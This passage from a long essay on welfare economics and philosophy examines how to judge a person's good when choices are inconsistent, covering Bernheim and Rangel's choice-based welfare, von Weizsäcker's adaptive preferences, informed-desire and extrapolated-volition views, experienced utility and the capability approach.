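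Purification ranks options by a person's choices in a single frame, whereas P\* ranks one option above another only if the person's choices in every frame support that ranking. This description of P\* is exact when any frame can accompany any set of options and the person chooses consistently within each frame. Choices in one frame can therefore block a ranking that choices in every other frame support.

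### From a price to an interval

Suppose one person shows both valuations from the mug experiment, valuing the mug at $7.12 when she owns it and at $3.12 when she is choosing between a mug and cash. Suppose also that ownership is the only frame that matters. She takes the mug over $2 in both frames, so the mug is better for her than $2. She takes $8 over the mug in both frames, so $8 is better for her than the mug. She chooses the mug over $5 when she owns it but takes the $5 when she doesn't, so P\* does not rank the two. In general, the mug is better for her than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12, and P\* does not rank it against the sums in between.

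An economist would normally report one figure for what the mug is worth to her, but Bernheim and Rangel use two. The first is the compensation above which a change and the payment together unambiguously leave her better off. The second is the compensation below which they unambiguously leave her worse off. For taking her mug away, these figures are $7.12 and $3.12.

A planner can often act on an interval. Suppose a scheme would give her a mug and charge her for it. At a charge of $2, she gains between $1.12 and $5.12, so the scheme is good for her by either valuation. At $8, she loses between $0.88 and $4.88. The planner lacks an answer only when the charge falls between the two valuations. At $5, for example, she could lose as much as $1.88 or gain as much as $2.12.

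Adding frames can widen the interval but never narrow it. If buying with her own money counted as a third frame, and she valued the mug as the buyers in the experiment did, the interval would start at $2.87.

If a person picks one option in one frame and a different option from the same set in another frame, P\* cannot rank either option above the other as long as both choices count. The welfare effect of changing only the frame is therefore always ambiguous, as Bernheim and Rangel point out. This is a serious limitation for anyone who designs choice architecture, because a nudge changes only the frame. Mary's employer can use P\* to decide to drop the Tin plan, but not to decide which of the remaining plans to make the default.

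### Leaving out misunderstood choices

The interval gets narrower if fewer choices count. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices made by people who had misperceived their options. American visitors to Britain, for example, often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they would rather be hit by a car than wait, so a planner should ignore that choice and consult the choices they make when they can see the traffic.

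Evidence of misperception has to come from something other than the choice itself. Imagine a man who picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. We should go by his choice of x if we learn that the room was dark, if an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, or if a brain scan shows damage to the circuits that process what he sees. On this account, a choice is a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and the person's choices in other situations contradict it. We can call it a mistake because he misunderstood what he was choosing, without judging what he ought to want.

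If the mug's owner wrongly believed that a famous potter had made it, a planner could discard her $7.12 valuation and keep the $3.12 one. But the sellers in the experiment could see exactly what they had and how much they would get for it. They had no false belief to correct, so the interval stays as wide as it was.

The correction in the pedestrian's case hardly brings back the judgments that the method was meant to avoid, because it relies on a fact about traffic and on the pedestrian's own behavior when he notices it. But Bernheim and Rangel's list of information failures also includes attending to only a few of the options, forgetting relevant facts, wrongly forecasting the consequences of a choice, and learning too slowly from experience. Suppose researchers found that people who sell their mugs stop missing them within a day. A planner might then discard the $7.12 because the owner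 had wrongly forecast how sorry she would be. This makes the normative assumption that what the mug is worth to her depends on how she will feel tomorrow, and she may not agree. Attention raises a similar problem, since the hungry workers were not wrong about what was in the snacks.

The refinement stays modest as long as it is limited to cases where the person held a false belief about the options and would acknowledge the mistake. If it goes further, it becomes preference purification again, though more openly. Bernheim and Rangel suggest labeling doubtful situations "provisionally suspect" and checking whether the conclusions change when those situations are put back in. A reader can then see how much of the narrowing depends on a disputed judgment.

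They are skeptical of two shortcuts for resolving conflicting choices. One is to ask the person which choice should count. Her answer is another choice made in another frame, so giving it special authority would be arbitrary. The other is to go with whatever she chooses in most frames. An analyst can invent any number of slight variations of a frame, so the count means little, and she may think most clearly in a rare frame.

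Another argument for keeping conflicting choices doesn't depend on the authority of choice. If people's wishes are as vague as Thoma thinks, someone who chooses differently on different days may be making a different permissible trade-off each time. An LSE blog post concludes that none of those choices should be discarded without specific grounds for suspecting a mistake, such as a false belief.

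### How much of the ranking survives

Critics object that P\* will rank almost nothing when context effects are strong, because a single contrary choice is enough to stop x from beating y. Bernheim and Rangel's own analysis of self-control shows how severe this problem can be. They consider a person who discounts everything that is not immediate by the same extra factor, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. Suppose the factor is 0.95, each period is a day, and she does not otherwise discount the future. She may make a plan today and abandon it tomorrow, when a temptation becomes immediate.

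For one spending plan to rank above another, she must never choose the second when the first is available, whatever opportunities she has to commit herself or change her mind along the way. This test is very demanding. A benefit that arrives after 100 days counts at 0.95^100, or about 0.6% of its full value, if it belongs to the first plan, but at 95% if it belongs to the second. Bernheim and Rangel accept that, in cases like this, their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

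They also prove that competitive markets without the standard market failures are efficient by their standard, almost regardless of how inconsistent consumers are, provided that every choice counts. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an outcome is inefficient in their sense only if there is another feasible outcome that every person unambiguously chooses over it. The more inconsistent people are, the fewer such alternatives there will be.

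Their main reply to the objection is that smaller inconsistencies leave smaller gaps in the ranking. As a person's choices approach those of someone with a single consistent ranking, P\* approaches that ranking and the interval for compensation shrinks to a point. If the mug's owner had asked for $3.20 instead of $7.12, very few policies would have fallen in the gap.

Bouacida and Martin, in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, examined how large the gaps are in practice, using standard data sets from the laboratory and the field. They tested P\* and the transitive core, a rule that Nishimura (2018) proposed in *The transitive core* for people whose mistakes make their preferences form cycles. Roughly, the transitive core ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y against every other option. Bouacida and Martin found that both criteria typically left little ambiguity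 about what someone should get from each set of options.

This is good evidence against the claim that P\* is nearly empty for ordinary choices. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligent modeler would find, because a data set contains only the frames that people encountered or researchers thought to try. A modeler that could predict choices in every possible frame could search for one in which a person would give up almost anything. Bernheim and Rangel foresee something like this, warning that inconsistency across all conceivable situations might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide", and they would exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. But a modeler can't tell whether a frame is manipulative just by predicting what someone would choose in it. As its predictions improved, it would increasingly need a theory of manipulation to have any ranking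 left.

Later work has mostly tried to make such judgments explicit. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to infer welfare from conflicting choices, and argue that theorists should state the values behind their method. They think normative individualism is the value most worth keeping, and warn that defining welfare in advance may violate it. To leave room for correcting errors, they replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker requirement they call consumer autonomy. P\* also weakens consumer sovereignty, since it is consistent with Mary's choice of Bronze but doesn't imply that Bronze is better for her.

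### Preferences that follow what a person has

Choices can also conflict because people change. Someone who has lived in Berlin for years may prefer Berlin to Paris, but would have preferred Paris after living there just as long. If the time of choice is part of the frame, P\* does not rank the two cities. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has argued since 1971 that we can sometimes rank such options anyway, by asking which changes a person would accept one at a time.

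The fullest version of the argument here comes from von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. He assumes that people's tastes settle if their circumstances stay the same for long enough. Write y ≻ₓ x when a person who has become used to x prefers y to x. His central condition is:

if y ≻ₓ x, then y ≻ᵧ x,

where the subscript γ-like mark on the right stands for being used to y. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris once she is used to it.

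Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive, but he means only that they favor what a person already has, and he counts tastes that never change as a special case. Other writers, such as Jon Elster in his work on sour grapes, call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get.

An improvement sequence is a series of changes in which the person prefers each change at the time and her tastes settle again afterward. Von Weizsäcker proves that, under certain conditions, such a sequence can never return a person to her starting point if her preferences favor what she already has.

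A simplified version of his two-good example shows why. A woman is used to eating a portions of bread and b portions of potatoes a week. Suppose she accepts a new diet, with a′ portions of bread and b′ of potatoes, exactly when

a/a′ + b/b′ < 2.

She will then never agree to halve either food in a single change, however much she gets of the other. Suppose she eats 16 portions of bread and 4 of potatoes, and someone offers her 8 of bread and 16 of potatoes. The sum is 16/8 + 4/16 = 2.25, which is more than 2, so she refuses. If she were already used to the second diet, she would refuse to switch to the first, because 8/16 + 16/4 = 4.5. She prefers whichever of the two diets she is used to.

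Now offer her 11 portions of bread and 8 of potatoes. The sum is about 1.95, and she accepts. Once she is used to this, offer her the diet that she refused before. The sum is now about 1.88, and she accepts that too. But no series of offers will take her back, because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product:

a/a′ + b/b′ ≥ 2√(ab/a′b′).

The left side can be below 2 only if a′b′ is greater than ab. Every change she accepts therefore raises the product of the two quantities, which goes from 64 to 88 to 128. The product ranks all the diets, and this ranking doesn't depend on what she is used to.

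Von Weizsäcker shows that such a measure exists much more generally. If no improvement sequence leads back to its starting point, and if what people end up buying at given prices doesn't depend on the tastes they started with, there is a function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. He considers this enough for welfare economics with changing tastes.

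### Where the result fails

The theorem applies to baskets of goods whose quantities can vary by small amounts. It assumes that more of everything is better, and that small changes in goods or tastes don't suddenly reverse a clear preference. It also places technical restrictions on how a person's preferences may vary with their habits. With more than two goods, for instance, someone who can get from x to z through y must also be able to get there through some mixture of x and z.

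These conditions are needed, because leaning toward what one has does not rule out circles by itself. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three options, which could be cities:

| City the person is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
| Paris | Rome | Paris | Berlin |
| Rome | Berlin | Rome | Paris |

A woman living in Berlin prefers Paris, and still prefers it after moving there. In the same way, she prefers Rome to Paris and Berlin to Rome, both before and after each move. Although every preference survives the move, she can keep circling through the three cities forever, pleased each time. Cities, careers and marriages do not come in small quantities that can be mixed, so the theorem applies better to weekly shopping than to the choices that shape a life.

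The view also fails for people who tire of what they have. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), von Weizsäcker calls their preferences "anti-adaptive" and accepts that a series of apparent improvements could lead them back to where they began. A taste for variety need not have this effect, since someone who wants fish after three days of meat may have stable tastes when judged over whole weeks. But that explanation doesn't cover someone who comes to dislike every job after five years.

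Another difficulty arises when people's starting point affects where they end up. Von Weizsäcker thinks they will then very likely settle on something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available. A planner who made only the changes they welcomed would leave them there.

Even where the mathematics works, it shows only which options a person could reach through changes she would welcome. To conclude that those options are better for her, von Weizsäcker adds an Improvement Axiom, which assumes that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying put, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they don't expect to end up back where they started. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for alcohol and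 tobacco. A drinker may welcome each extra glass as his taste for alcohol grows and still have good reason not to start.

Vanberg also worries about how a planner would use V, which ranks the potato diet above the bread diet even though the woman who is used to bread refuses to switch. If V measures what is truly better for her, the planner seems entitled to make her switch at once, as a parent might make a child practice the piano. Von Weizsäcker wanted his theory to support individual freedom, and Vanberg doubts that using it this way would do so. He adds that if what matters is that people choose for themselves, nobody needs a single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether people's preferences favor what they already have.

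## The view that the good is what a person would want after ideal reflection

Vanberg's drinker welcomes each extra glass partly because he can't foresee where the drinking will lead. If he could compare a life of heavy drinking with a sober one, he might not want the next glass at all. So perhaps a welfare modeler should ask what people would want if they understood everything relevant to the choice, and pay less attention to what they accept one step at a time. On this view, which philosophers call an informed-desire account of wellbeing, a person's good still depends on their wants, but on those they would have if they knew far more than they do.

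Preference purification tries to recover an existing ranking that a person's mistakes obscure. An informed-desire account doesn't require one, because learning about an option can create a new desire. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Eating some would be good for him even though he doesn't want it now.

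On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a coauthor trace the idea at least as far back as the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered identifying a man's future good with what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Later philosophers objected that someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know. They concluded that a person's good is what her informed self would advise her to pursue.

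### Advice from a better-informed self

The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) and a companion paper. Railton imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. A's good is what A+ would want A to want. This may differ from what A+ wants for himself, as the passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms* shows.

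Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells the main example. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. His informed counterpart knows that clear liquids would help him and milk would not, and so would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. They are good for Lonnie even though he doesn't want them.

Railton's view explains how Lonnie can be wrong about his own good without anyone else's values settling the matter, and how he might find out. If he happens to drink clear liquid and feels better, he will tend to want it the next time he is ill, so experience can bring his wants closer to his interests. The standard is specific to Lonnie because his idealized counterpart starts from his body, his circumstances and his concerns. Railton doubts that any one kind of life would suit everyone.

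The account also seems well suited to an adviser with vast knowledge. Critics have long objected that nobody could know much about what such an idealized person would want, but this objection is weaker when the adviser is a superintelligent modeler. It could diagnose Lonnie, forecast how he would feel after each drink and predict what he would say if he knew all this.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that if a person's wants make things good, there is no reason to improve those wants through ideal reflection first. We change a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a watch with a run-down battery would be just as accurate.

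Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates between flavors and varies the order, so that they respond to the ice cream and not to whatever they tasted before it. These precautions make sense even if only people's tastes determine which flavor is best for them. In the same way, information lets a person's wants respond to what an option is really like. This is a good defense of adding knowledge, but it gives much less support to other improvements that philosophers often make to the ideal self, such as calm, empathy or consistency. It is also unclear what would keep a person's experience of one life from affecting their response to the next.

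### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, turned a similar idea into a goal for such a system in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's "volition" is for box B, and an AI would have to extrapolate it from a model of his mind and from what it knew about the boxes.

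In another example, Yudkowsky corrects for more than missing facts. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. An AI that modeled Fred with less hatred would predict that his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition, relying on Fred's own wish to change.

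The full proposal covers all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would give weight only to the desires that people would want it to count, and look for wishes on which they agreed. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become a poor guide:

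| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolation could come out in several ways | Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict one another | Fred won't want the banana if he gets it, and will complain if he doesn't |
| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as they are now | Fred's future self wants something that he finds incomprehensible |

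When humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave their options open and wait. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the results are too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

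Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules before he published them. He came to see the rules on agreement as part of one possible good future, and thought the AI's starting procedure did not need to include them. He meant that procedure only as a first step, which could replace itself with whatever people's extrapolated wishes favored. He also allowed that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He would accept any of them as long as people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". But someone has to judge what counts as nice, and the final procedures may differ on that too.

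An AI that combines everyone's extrapolated wishes may first have to extrapolate each person's, which crazy88 and the coauthor point out is close to consulting A+. But they argue that an AI using extrapolation to find out what is good for someone only needs to be accurate enough, whereas philosophers who define a person's good as the advice of an ideal self need a plausible answer in every case. Small errors are therefore tolerable for the AI, but this doesn't help if the procedure gives two answers and there is no fact about which is more accurate.

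### Whether one mind can judge every life

Lonnie's counterpart has to know only about drinks, but someone choosing between entering a monastery and raising five children needs a counterpart who understands both lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel argued that the full-information approach is unworkable because a person must live some lives to evaluate them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias.

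Perhaps the counterpart could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next so that earlier lives don't affect how it experiences later ones, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering years of monastic silence alongside years of family life is very different from living those years as a monk, so the counterpart might not be able to judge the monastery as the monk would. Sobel adds that the process might drive the counterpart insane. Even if it stayed sane, it might be so used to its own perfection that it would see an ordinary life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

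*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains why lives are harder to compare than flavors, according to Norlin's (1995) review. Your tastes end up the same whether you eat licorice or peach ice cream. But someone deciding whether to become sympathetic or stubbornly obtuse toward other people is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A counterpart who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own with which to prefer either.

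Norlin thinks Rosati shows how puzzling such a being is, but doesn't prove that it is impossible. A superintelligent modeler might not need one anyway. It could predict what the sympathetic and obtuse versions of a person would each say about their own lives, without appreciating either life from the inside. But it would still have two verdicts, each reached with sensibilities the other version lacks.

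In one proposal, which crazy88 and the coauthor adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. No member has to live more than one life, so amnesia is unnecessary. However, no member can compare their own life with all the others. The result also depends heavily on who is chosen, because if most possible lives would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random would be mostly mad.

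Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their counterparts want. For example, a man who freely tells his friends their faults might lack the empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. His counterpart would have that empathy, but he may be no more moved by its advice than someone who hates chocolate would be by the tastes of an imaginary chocolate lover. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting people's ideals for themselves among their present motives. On this view, the counterpart's advice appeals to something the blunt man already cares about if he wishes he were kinder, but it may not if he is content to be blunt.

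Zhuang raises a similar worry with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If the festival is good for him because he already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted a more independent standard. If only his idealized self would love music, Zhuang sees no reason for the actual David to go, since he may feel nothing for it. And if only the idealized David could tell what is good for him, the account risks being circular, since his good would depend on what he thinks is good.

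The case of the indifferent David is a weaker objection than it seems, because his idealized counterpart has to say what it wants for David as he is. If David would only stand in a field feeling bored, the counterpart can tell him to stay home. The case is harder if he would be bored for a month and then love music for the next 40 years. The counterpart would then have to decide how much David's present indifference counts, and knowing more about David or music would not settle that.

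### Which way of reflecting?

Each of these theories needs a route from the actual person to the ideal one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asks what could make one route the right one. He first imagines a robot called Clippy, whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. An engineer could make Clippy much more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. But the engineer could also find out what Clippy values by reading the goal, so there would be no need to idealize Clippy.

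Carlsmith assumes that a person's values, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and ideal reflection is supposed to make them coherent. We therefore can't test a way of reflecting by asking whether it preserved the person's values, because its result is supposed to determine what those values are. Brainwashing clearly doesn't count as ideal reflection, even though it can also leave someone with coherent values. Other cases are harder. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows that it would convert him has to decide whether his ideal self would have read it.

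Full information makes the problem worse, because a mind that could hold it would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version's favorite world is full of tiny mirrored machines that carry out a computation he can't understand. It tells him that the computation is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has recognized something precious or has become so alien that it is him only in name.

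A defender could say that the facts determine the right procedure, since someone with full information has nothing left to learn. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this but thinks it leaves too much open. If ordinary knowledge doesn't settle which of two conflicting things to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how complete knowledge could. The order in which you learn things also matters, as does how far you give up strong intuitions in favor of a simple principle.

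Another possibility is to use the method of reflection that the person actually favors. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to want. This approach also gives special authority to desires about desires. If Harriet wants her coworker to fail and also wants to be rid of that desire, a defender of the approach has to explain why the second desire should take priority. People can also favor bad methods. Someone might want to stop inquiring early and keep a comforting false belief forever.

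Correcting such people by appealing to the procedure they would favor if they were idealized is circular, like defining the best voting method as the one that the best voting method would select. A weaker test is whether people endorse a procedure after going through it, but a skilled brainwasher could also pass that test by leaving victims grateful for the change.

### One person, two settled answers

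Suppose that Nadia can take a research post abroad, move back to be near her aging parents, or stay in her present job. Before she decides, she plans to read a novel that makes a powerful case for living by one's own projects, and to spend a month helping at a hospice. Whichever she does first shapes how she takes the other:

| Nadia's view beforehand | After the novel | After the hospice |
|---|---|---|
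| Undecided | Her own work comes first | Caring for others comes first |
| Her own work comes first | No change | No change |
| Caring for others comes first | No change | No change |

If she reads the novel first, she admires the hospice nurses but thinks that nursing is their project and that she should get on with hers. If she goes to the hospice first, she finds the novel well written and rather cold. Either way she has both experiences, believes nothing false and reasons equally well, and repeating either experience would not change her mind. Each version of her also knows about the other route and prefers her own, because it taught her what she now thinks matters. These are their rankings:

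- Novel first: abroad ≻ parents ≻ present job
- Hospice first: parents ≻ abroad ≻ present job

A modeler could predict all of this. If only these two routes counted, it could conclude that Nadia should leave her present job, since both versions of her rank it last. It could also look for a flaw in one of the routes. If an invented statistic in the novel had persuaded her, the modeler would have good reason to discount her conversion.

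Without a flaw like that, it could not conclude that either going abroad or moving home would be better for her. Suppose she has a 70% chance of reading the novel first, because her sister owns a copy. Then she favors going abroad in 70% of her likely futures, but that figure mostly reflects her sister owning the novel. Having her read a chapter after each hospice shift would not give a neutral result either, because it would be a third route with its own influence on how she took each chapter.

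The example shows that full information and self-endorsement don't guarantee a single answer, though it leaves open how often people are like Nadia. Carlsmith allows that many ways of reflecting may lead to roughly the same conclusions, in which case the choice between those ways would matter little.

### What to do when the answers differ

The most cautious reply is to act only where the end points of reflection agree. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to start. This rule works like Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, with ways of reflecting in place of frames, and has the same weakness. A modeler that searched every possible sequence of experiences would probably find one after which Nadia would want to keep her job, so it would have to exclude some sequences as unreasonable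 before it could conclude anything.

Leaving options open is also not always possible. If both of Nadia's offers expire on Friday, a modeler that waits until her reflections agree may leave her in the one job that both versions of her reject. Yudkowsky's rule works best for preventing disasters that almost any version of a person would want to avoid.

A more relaxed reply is that going abroad and moving home both count as acceptable answers to the question of what is good for Nadia. Many useful concepts are vague. We can tell that some people are bald without knowing exactly how few hairs make a person bald. This fits Thoma's view that a person's good can be indeterminate within a range. A modeler can still help someone stay within that range, but it needs another reason to steer them toward one part of it.

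The range can also be too wide. If Nadia were already sure she wanted to be near her parents, she would have something to lose by treating every end point as equally good. She might be unmoved if told that she would have felt differently after reading a certain novel, and that wouldn't obviously be a mistake.

That suggests letting her choose how to reflect, after telling her where each route leads. Carlsmith comes close to this position. He thinks people partly create their values by choosing, and that their possible ideal selves are advisers they may or may not follow. He would readily listen to a ghostly version of himself that could visit any place or time but was not much smarter than he is. He would trust it less if it built a civilization of ghosts whose concerns he could no longer understand. He thinks a person could reject an ideal self even if every route led to the same one. When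 a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to obey him.

This reply preserves Nadia's independence but loses much of what made the account attractive. Her ideal self was supposed to be the standard by which her present choices could be judged wrong, but now one of those choices decides which ideal self counts. Carlsmith says he has not worked out how such a choice could be more than arbitrary. A modeler could still correct Nadia if she misunderstood where a route led. Once she understood, it could tell her that she would be glad of her choice whether she went abroad or moved home, but she would still have to decide.

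## The view that wellbeing does not depend on what people prefer

Nadia's two informed selves disagree about what she should want, but a modeler could still forecast how she would feel from day to day if she moved home, how healthy she would be abroad, and how many close friends she would have in either place. Some philosophers and economists think that facts of this kind determine how good a life is for the person living it, whatever that person prefers. Some count only the quality of the person's experience. Others list several things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, that they consider good for people whether or not people want them.

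If either group is right, inconsistent preferences are a much smaller problem. Mary prefers whichever health plan is the default, but one of the two plans may cause her more worry and pain. A modeler could choose the other plan without asking which of her preferences is the true one.

### Adding up moments

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two things that economists have called "utility". Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices don't reveal that one of them hurts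 him.

To measure experienced utility, a researcher asks people to rate how they feel from moment to moment, for example by moving a knob. Zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The total for an episode is then

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the rating at time t, and v is a function that turns ratings into amounts we can add up, with v(0) = 0. On a graph, this is the area above the neutral line minus the area below it. Kahneman and his coauthors prove that totals take this form exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

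- Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged.
- Improving any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

On this view, a minute of pain counts the same at the start of an episode as at the end. Fatigue, dread and fond memories count too, but only through how they make someone feel at the time.

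People don't remember their experiences this way. In one experiment, 32 people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

For 21 of them, pain fell noticeably during the extra half minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. Suppose that the pain peaked at 8.5 after 60 seconds and then fell steadily, that the ratings are already amounts we can add, and that the first 60 seconds contain a total pain of A:

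| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain added up over time | A | A + 30 × 6.45, or about A + 194 |
| Average of the worst moment and the last | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, but 17 of the 21 chose the long trial. People's memories of an episode mostly follow the average in the bottom row, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. In a later study of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of the patients, without telling them. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

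The cold-water experiment is a good case for looking past choices, because the people who chose the longer trial did not especially like cold water. They pulled their hands out as soon as they could, and people who compare descriptions of two such trials side by side almost always pick the shorter one. Even so, Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgment has already established experience as the right standard. The colonoscopy study shows why that judgment matters. It tested whether a better memory of the examination would make patients more willing to return for another, and a patient might reasonably accept an extra minute of discomfort for that benefit.

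Most people seem to care about more than how their lives feel. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) imagines a pill that produces every sensation of a two-week vacation, along with the conviction that it really happened. He suspects that many people would choose the real vacation, and sees no valid reason to overrule them. A defender of the experience view could answer that these people are mistaken about their own good, or care about something besides it, but would then be overruling a choice that does not rest on a false belief.

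### Things that are good whether or not we want them

Philosophers who would refuse the pill often hold an objective list theory, the view that several things are in themselves good for people. For instance, the list might include real friendships but not the illusion of having friends.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a closely related idea called the capability approach. They distinguish functionings, which are what people do and are, from capabilities, which are what people are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food may be equally hungry, but only the first is able to eat. A government that aims to protect capabilities would make sure everyone can eat and let people decide whether to fast. Nussbaum has proposed a list of central capabilities that includes bodily health, play and control over one's environment. Sen has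 declined to fix a list and would leave the selection to public discussion.

The strongest argument for looking past preferences comes from what Jon Elster calls adaptive preferences. His example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In Elster's account, this happens unconsciously, because it hurts to want something out of reach. Sen saw the same process in people living in severe poverty. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness or desire-fulfilment after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies".

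A woman who has never had enough to eat may say that she is content. Her answers may be the same in every frame, so the unambiguous choice relation would reflect them. Telling her more may not change what she wants, since she may already know how other people eat. Measuring her moods may not reveal a problem either, because she may really feel cheerful. A list that includes nourishment implies that something is badly wrong with her situation, as most people would expect.

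It is uncertain how common such cases are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970. It found that among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. However, David Clark concluded that evidence from developing countries gives the adaptation argument only limited support.

### When adapted wants still count

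People constantly adjust their wants to what is possible, and this is often wise. A violinist who injures her hand may come to love conducting, and that love still seems to count even though she developed it after losing something else. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. This works well for the violinist, who can look back at the change and approve of it, but less well for the hungry woman, whose appraisal may have adapted along with her wants.

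Another reply is that critics have misunderstood what such people prefer. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends preference satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing against the objection that poor women adapt their wants to their circumstances. It contends that this objection depends on a questionable concept of preference. A woman who picks the least bad of her options may still prefer one that nobody has offered her. If so, her own preferences explain why she is badly off, and the explanation doesn't require a list of things that are good for people whatever they prefer.

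The philosopher Serene Khader takes a position between these two sides. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and the person might change it after examining it and living in better conditions. She rejects Elster's view that such preferences are irrational, and thinks people who have them usually still want much of what is good for them.

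Khader warns that outsiders easily see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may assume that someone choosing among bad options would want the same thing if she had good ones, or mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. They may also overlook trade-offs. A woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, despite the risk of HIV, may be protecting her income and physical safety, which she would lose if she angered him. Khader thinks development workers should start from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out with the people concerned what should change.

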